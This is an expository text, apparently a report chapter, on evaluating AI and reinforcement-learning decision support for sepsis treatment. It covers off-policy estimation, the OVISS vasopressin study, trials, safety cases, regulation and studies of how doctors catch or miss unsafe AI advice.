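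Under the doctors, 62 patients survived. The estimate for the new policy is

(14 × 4 + 48 × 0.25) / (20 × 4 + 80 × 0.25) = 68/100

or 68% survival. This estimate is less certain than 100 patients would suggest, because most of the weight is on 20 of them. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 31.

Treatment usually involves many decisions, and the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If a doctor has a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of ten steps, only one patient in 1,024 gets the policy's treatment throughout, and that patient's weight is 1,024. A database of 10,000 patients then contains about ten whose records can be used. If doctors never gave the recommended treatment, the database has no records to reweight.

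Hidden reasons for treatment are a worse problem, because a larger database does not help. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* gives an example. Staff often withdraw vasopressors when they move a patient to comfort care, and the records have no label for this. Suppose 16 of the 80 patients without vasopressin were receiving comfort care, and all 16 died. Of the other 64, 48 (75%) survived, compared with 70% of patients given vasopressin. If the remaining patients were otherwise alike, and the 16 would have died in any case, the new policy would save about 60 patients in 100. That is two fewer than the doctors saved, although the formula predicted six more.

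### The OVISS vasopressin study

Large changes in treatment can depend on such estimates. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide, hour by hour, whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving noradrenaline. They trained the system on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline, typically 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute instead of 0.37.

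The best-known result is an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). It compares hours in which doctors happened to do what the system advised with hours in which they did something else, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. No doctor saw the advice, so this was not a trial of the system. In 2,362 patients, doctors started vasopressin and the system also recommended starting it at some point, but the recommended and actual starts fell in the same hour in only 338.

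The team also used importance sampling, which put the system 31 points ahead of the doctors on the reward scale (interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients kept out of training, the lead was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). These points cannot be converted into lives. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a critique by clinicians, reports that the reward deducted 20 points for a death. But the system's lead on the mortality part of the reward alone was 29 points, more than it could gain on that scale by preventing every death, so the published scores must use a different scale.

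To judge whether a hidden reason could explain the odds ratio, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. The usual method for a common outcome first takes the square root of the odds ratio to approximate a risk ratio, which gives 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted. Then

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor that made both death and departure from the system's advice 1.46 times as likely could therefore explain the whole association. By the same formula, one that made both about 1.27 times as likely would be enough to make the association statistically insignificant. Murray and colleagues point out that the data did not record which antibiotics were chosen or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

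The investigators also checked for a spurious link between following the advice and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found none, but this does little to rule out confounding. Hidden illness makes death more likely in both odd and even hours, so the check would not detect it.

The association also varied with design choices. It weakened to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and was not statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The system outperformed three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug later than current practice, and suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold for comparison. They also note that small rewards for lowering the noradrenaline dose can add up over many hours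 and outweigh the penalty for death.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), according to the same critique. OVISS addressed a narrower question about timing, so both results can be right. But the trials make a large benefit less likely, and OVISS is a better reason to run a trial than to change treatment.

### When estimators disagree

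A team can check an importance sampling estimate against one from fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward under the new policy. Fitted Q evaluation avoids the enormous weights of importance sampling but depends on that model being right. The thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied both methods to three vasopressor policies that all looked clinically plausible. The estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the thesis could not establish which policy was best.

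*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III to compare two extreme policies for sepsis, always giving intravenous fluid and never giving it. The scores below measure organ failure, apparently summed over several steps, and lower is better:

| Policy | Standard estimator | Estimator that allows for hidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
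| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The second estimator rates always giving fluid as clearly better than never giving it, while the first cannot distinguish the two policies. No doctor would follow either policy. An estimator that cannot distinguish such extremes is unlikely to detect the much smaller difference between two sensible policies.

*Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes beat trained ones.

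Zhao recommends reporting results from at least two families of estimator, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions that the records barely cover. If the estimators disagree, the team should report the disagreement as a finding instead of choosing the most favourable figure. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the estimators use the same incomplete records.

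### Silent running

In silent running, a hospital operates the system on live patient data without showing its output to the treating staff. This can expose faults that tests on archived records miss. For instance, a research database may store a lactate result under the time a nurse took the blood, although the ward received the result an hour later. A model tested on the archive would then get the result an hour earlier than it could in practice.

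Silent running also shows how often the model breaks its rules with current patients and how often it has too little data to advise. It cannot show whether doctors would follow the advice or what would happen if they did. Doctors still choose the treatment, so once they disagree with the model about a dose, silent running cannot show what the model would recommend next for a patient who had received the dose it advised.

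The AI Clinician's developers planned two studies of this kind. The first, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, is registered as a test in two NHS trusts with an estimated 15 patients. It excludes people who are not receiving full active care, which removes one of the hidden reasons for low doses. The second, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, including the doctors who assess it.

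Neither entry reports results. The first study's entry lists it as still enrolling, but the XP2 entry describes it as a completed study in which off-duty doctors viewed batches of patient data. XP2 is marked as not yet enrolling. Micocci and colleagues published interviews, but these used a prepared case, so they do not supply the missing results.

Fifteen patients are enough to test the data connection but far too few to show that the advice is safe. If the system gave none of them a dangerous recommendation, the true share of patients who would receive one could still be as high as 18%.

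The first entry also includes an estimate that the system could lower mortality by 10% in relative terms. The values published in 2018 implied a reduction of more than 60%, so the team seems to expect far less from the system in practice than its off-policy evaluation suggested.

### Randomised trials

A trial can sometimes test the main idea behind a policy without using the software. OVISS suggests that doctors should start vasopressin earlier, and the VASSPR trial directly compares earlier with later use. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, hospitals encourage doctors to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of noradrenaline per kg per minute. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold for an individual patient.

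BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 31, 2026, but no results. The trial could be too small to detect a real benefit. About 41% of the OVISS test patients died in hospital. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied directly to them, mortality would fall to about 36%, and a simple trial would need roughly 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

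Trials are needed to find out what happens when doctors use the software. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for such trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Half tested AI and half tested other computerised decision support. In eight trials, the software improved at least one measure of the care process, such as earlier recognition of deterioration or closer adherence to a protocol. It reduced mortality in only two, one of a sepsis prediction model and the other of a machine learning early-warning system. Both systems predict danger and leave doctors to choose the treatment. The review also found that reports often did not state which version of the algorithm the trial used.

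A trial in two San Diego emergency departments shows why a better process may not mean better health. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomised 66 physicians. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, used each sepsis patient's record at discharge to assess whether the care had met the government's SEP-1 measure. Physicians in one group then received an email about what they had done well or missed. The others received feedback three or four months later, and only if their case was in the hospital's usual monthly sample of 20. The software therefore influenced how physicians treated and documented their next patients, but gave no advice at the bedside.

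Care met the measure for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other group, a difference of 13 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial, with 301 patients, was too small to determine whether feedback affected either.

Most of the improvement came from the requirement for 30 mL of fluid per kg. Physicians did not meet it for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the other group. However, they can also meet it by documenting a good reason to give less fluid. A larger share of patients received the full volume with feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant, so some of the improvement may have come from better documentation.

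The measure itself may also be a poor guide to patients' health. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which patients whose care failed SEP-1 were older and had more complex illness. After the researchers accounted for these differences, meeting the measure was no longer associated with lower mortality.

The trial has other weaknesses. Physicians knew which group they were in, and a physician who rated the paper by Boussina and colleagues for a McMaster University service warned that this could have affected which patients they treated. After some physicians left or saw no eligible patients, the feedback group had 30 physicians and 180 patients, and the other group had 23 physicians and 121 patients. Three experienced reviewers also checked every eligible case, so the trial tested the model and the reviewers together, and the team improved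 the system during the trial. The team had designed the work as quality improvement and registered the trial only afterwards, at the journal's request. Clinical Trials Arena identifies the software as a product of Clariyon, whose chief medical officer appears to be one of the paper's authors.

### Monitoring after launch

A successful trial covers one version of the software in particular hospitals at a particular time. Staff, patients and treatments change afterwards, and a supplier may update the model. Zhao advises tracking the model's recommendations, outcomes in different groups, overrides and data quality, and deciding in advance what would prompt a review or a return to the previous version. Checks can come too late. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospitals had already widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model when independent researchers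 found its faults.

A hospital needs a limit on monthly violations that separates a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose a system breaks a rule twice a month on average. If nothing has changed, four or more violations will still occur by chance in about one month in seven, so a review each time would waste effort. Seven or more would occur in fewer than one month in 200, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate. Staff should investigate every violation that could kill a patient.

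Outcomes are harder to monitor because the system affects them. If an alert leads a nurse to give antibiotics early and the patient never goes into shock, the record may make the alert look like a false alarm. Retraining the model on that record would teach it not to flag similar patients. Hospitals therefore need to record which advice staff saw and what they did about it. For an important system, they could also continue to randomise some uses where this is ethical.

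### From test results to a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It should connect each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to its tests, and each test to the doubts that remain. Here is part of one for an invented sepsis dosing system, for the hazard of a sudden change in vasopressor dose:

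| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom recommends a dangerous jump | Two patients with a jump in 3,000 relevant held-out patients, so a rate of at most about 0.2% | Four-hour records hide how fast nurses changed the dose |
| A shield blocks the jumps that remain | Tests of every pair of old and new doses | The recorded current dose may be wrong |
| The data connection works | Three months of silent running, with every missing or late dose investigated | A software update could break the connection |
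| Doctors catch wrong doses that reach the screen | Experiments with doctors in a simulated ward | Doctors may be less alert on a real night shift |
| The hospital would notice a change | Monthly counts, and a named doctor who can switch the system off | Rare failures may take years to show up |

A reviewer can use the last column to decide what to test next. If the recorded dose is often wrong, for example, the hospital could take the dose directly from the infusion pump. An off-policy estimate of lives saved may justify a trial, but it does not belong in this table because it provides no evidence that any hazard is under control.

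Zhao proposes an "evidence card" that could accompany such an argument, listing the study's assumptions, the policies the team rejected, and the most advanced stage of testing the system has reached. OVISS and the AI Clinician have both been tested on other hospitals' records, but there are no published results from live use of either system.

### What regulators require

England requires a safety case for health software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. Manufacturers and organisations must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case report and make a qualified clinician responsible for the work. The standards regulate this process but do not set a maximum rate at which a product may violate its safety requirements, so both parties have to justify the risk they accept.

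The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. By law, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support the professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying mainly on the software. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA now generally does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A system that recommends vasopressor doses from a neural network would probably still count as a device, since a doctor treating a collapsing patient has little time to review its reasoning.

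The European Union's AI Act will add duties such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the EU's existing medical device rules.

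## How doctors respond to unsafe advice

The safety case for the sepsis system includes the claim that doctors catch wrong doses that reach the screen. The US exemption for decision-support software also relies on a professional who can judge each recommendation. If doctors nearly always rejected unsafe advice, a policy that occasionally broke its rules would do little harm. Researchers have tested whether doctors reject such advice by giving them bad recommendations about simulated patients or written cases.

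### A simulated ward with invented advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the software. A researcher played the bedside nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor prescribed again and said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

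The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, defined much as in the AI Clinician project. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. These are the results for all 228 decisions:

| Doctor's response | Safe advice (152 decisions) | Unsafe advice (76 decisions) |
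|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommended doses | 29% | 83% |
| Would stop them or asked for senior help | – | 92% |
| Asked for a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |

Doctors therefore let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help. The 92% figure is slightly generous because it counts every request for a senior colleague's help as stopping the advice, and doctors with at least five years' experience in intensive care stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves. Less experienced doctors stopped 79%, but they asked for second opinions much more often (70% compared with 28%). When those requests are included, they did about as well as their seniors.

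A doctor can reject a dose and still move towards it. The team measured this with a simple ratio:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is the change in a doctor's chosen dose divided by the gap between the first choice and the recommendation. If a doctor first chooses 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline per kg per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.80, and settles on 0.26, the influence is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1, even if the doctor would have stopped a machine from giving 0.80. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. On average, noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned. Doctors who shifted their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion.

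Each doctor faced two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. After unsafe advice, they looked at the software's screen 37% more often than after safe advice. But they did not look more at its explanations, which included the five most influential measurements and the predicted effect on mortality. They also did not look back more at the monitor, the chart or the patient.

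The doctors may have recognised the extreme doses by comparing them with the dose they had just chosen. This works when a recommendation is several times too high, but less well when it is only moderately wrong or when the error comes from something in the chart that the doctor also missed. The study included only 19 doctors, so it could have missed a modest increase in checking.

### Why the result may not carry over to a hospital

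Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. They had a reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had told them that the software had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it in live use. A third of the advice was unsafe, and the researchers asked each time whether the doctor would stop it. Doctors may be less alert after months of sensible recommendations, when nobody is asking them that question.

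A real ward also has safeguards that the simulation lacked. Nurses usually adjust the dose themselves, so an experienced nurse might question an absurd order. The nurse in the study could only give standard answers and, in the challenge cases, argue for the unsafe dose.

### When poor advice led to better decisions

When advice is poor but not dangerous, doctors may respond in more useful ways than accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), using a real model built from MIMIC-IV. The model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the current patient and groups them by treatment into 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It then recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

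In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 other patients, the model scored 2.97 points higher than the original doctors, on a scale where survival earned +15 and death −15. It did significantly worse in two kinds of complex case than in simpler ones. It scored 1.43 points below the doctors where plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 below where many organ systems had abnormal results. Neither deficit was statistically significant on its own. Confounding may be part of the problem. One sample screen shows a recommendation to stop fluid and wean the patient off vasopressors, which doctors mostly do for patients who are already recovering.

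The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases based on six complex patients. Each physician decided on treatment for four to six of them, choosing from 14 to 16 options per case, and had no advice for one case picked at random. Five experts had rated every option without seeing the model's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient. The team randomised physicians to one of three kinds of advice:

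| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. But no kind of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice. The team originally planned to compare the experts' full seven-point ratings, and on that measure the single recommendation's advantage over the options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

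The single recommendation caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was similar for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, the share of decisions in which they chose a neighbouring option, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor support, also rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this could be chance (p = 0.09). In those cases, neighbouring options were optimal far more often than options further away.

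Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They suggest that when a recommendation conflicts with a physician's plan, it prompts the physician to reassess the patient and move partway towards the recommendation. One participant spent more time thinking because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". However, only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and five of them were in the group with a single recommendation.

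A simpler possible explanation is that physicians compromised between their own plans and the software's advice. If a physician plans too much vasopressor and the software recommends too little, a compromise will be better than either, even if the physician has thought no harder about the patient. If the physician's plan was already right, compromising makes it worse. Six cases are too few to distinguish better reasoning from a lucky compromise. A new experiment could do so by including cases where the physician plans too little treatment and the software recommends even less, or where the physician plans too much and the software recommends even more.

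The experiment and the simulated ward study also measured different things. A treatment without the top rating may still help the patient, so the model's low score does not mean that two-thirds of its advice was unsafe.

### Errors that look plausible

Doctors miss many more errors when the wrong answer looks reasonable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions for half of the physicians, and this group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment.

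That average includes three cases with correct advice. If the physicians did equally well on those, they lost about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who did could have been around 40 points.

Experience only partly protects doctors from following wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

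Doctors' confidence is not a reliable sign of whether the software's advice is correct. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy.

In a trial reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), doctors in a children's emergency department caught some types of error far more often than others. They checked 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model and removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. An invented statement stands out to a doctor who knows the patient, whereas a wrong expansion, such as "mitral stenosis" for an "MS" that meant multiple sclerosis,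 can look like ordinary medical text. Reviewers found no discrepancy with serious consequences in the final records for physicians, so these misses did not amount to dangerous advice.

Checking is still worthwhile. The review *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes produced by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something missing. This matters for language models, because most of their severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

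Records from AI Consult's early use in routine care in Kenya show that clinical officers kept harmful advice out of the final notes only 42% of the time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* also reports that officers changed nothing because of the tool in 62% of visits, so they were not accepting its advice automatically. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that a typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which left little time to weigh each comment.

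### Tired doctors

Workload may affect whether doctors read advice at all. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a language-model tool in a busy emergency department. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% four hours later.

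Overall use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but tiredness within a shift cannot explain a decline over weeks unless shifts became longer or harder. Doctors may also have lost interest in a new tool. The study did not measure how well tired doctors spot errors.

A tool that doctors must open can do no harm when they ignore it, but they also miss its warnings. Software that displays advice automatically, as AI Consult does, still influences doctors when they are tired.

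### How many unsafe recommendations get through

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe, roughly the share of data points at which the retrained AI Clinician broke one of its four rules. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 200 are unsafe. If doctors stop 83% of them, the number that get through is

10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.83) = 34

The 95% confidence interval for the 83% runs from 75% to 91%, which means that between 18 and 50 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000 recommendations would get past doctors. An intensive care unit with 20 sepsis patients, each getting a recommendation every four hours, would reach 10,000 recommendations in 12 weeks, so about three unsafe ones a week would get past its doctors.

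The doctors would also reject 29% of the 9,800 safe recommendations, or 2,842. Only about one in 18 rejections would be of unsafe advice. Rejecting safe advice does no harm when the doctor's own plan is equally good, but it removes much of the benefit the system could offer.

Catch rates from other studies give very different totals for the same 200 errors. These studies involved different tasks, so the table shows a range of possibilities and not a forecast for sepsis:

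| Type of error | Share caught | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme sepsis doses, counting requests for senior help | 92% | 16 |
| Extreme sepsis doses, counting only stops | 83% | 34 |
| Wrong mammogram grade, very experienced readers | 46% | 109 |
| Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics | 42% | 117 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 27% | 145 |
| Wrong mammogram grade, inexperienced readers | 20% | 160 |

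Some of the mammogram errors probably had other causes, since even the very experienced readers graded about 18% incorrectly when the suggestion was right.

None of these studies measured catch rates in tired doctors, so the effect of fatigue has to be assumed. If a doctor late in a shift caught 60% of extreme doses instead of 83%, the number missed out of 200 would rise from 34 to 80. If the errors were subtle and the catch rate fell from 30% to 20%, the number missed would rise from 140 to 160. Fatigue adds fewer misses in the second case because doctors were already missing most of the subtle errors.

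A shield also changes the calculation, because it removes the errors that doctors catch best. Suppose 150 of the 200 unsafe recommendations are extreme doses and 50 are subtle errors, and doctors catch 83% of the extreme doses and 30% of the subtle errors. If a shield blocks every extreme dose, doctors see only the 50 subtle errors and miss 35 of them. A developer who applied the 83% rate to those 50 would expect doctors to miss only eight or nine, and would underestimate the danger by a factor of about four.

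### Designing for missed errors

The software can ask for the doctor's plan before it shows its own, as in Jia's workflow and the simulated ward. Doctors can then compare the advice with the dose they chose. The software could also prompt them to look again only when the two plans differ widely. These experiments did not test whether asking for the doctor's plan first is safer than showing the advice first, and doctors may not have time to record a plan in an emergency.

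Flags can direct attention to doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number with a traffic light. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general and case-specific cues together, so it cannot show which one helped.

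A wrong flag can also do harm. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, when the software advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Flags based on explicit rules are easier to check because the screen can show the rule and the measurement together: "MAP is 98; the recommended vasopressor dose is above the limit for patients over 95." This also puts the patient's data where doctors in the simulated ward were already looking. Such flags have to be rare, or staff will dismiss them as they do other alerts.

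Second opinions should be easy to get, especially for junior doctors, but a hospital cannot rely on requests alone. At the rates in the simulated ward, 10,000 recommendations would lead to about 3,640 requests, of which only 114 would concern unsafe advice. Doctors would make many of these requests even without the software's advice, since they wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any. The software could automatically send cases to a senior doctor when a recommendation breaks a rule or differs greatly from the first doctor's plan. The senior doctor should form a view before seeing the recommendation, to avoid being swayed by the same error.

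Hospitals also need to measure the errors doctors miss. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners who use AI to write notes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but they could report only the errors they noticed. Yesil recommends comparing the software's original output with the final record to find errors that doctors missed during review. For drug doses, a hospital could have independent clinicians review a sample of accepted recommendations, including some from night shifts.
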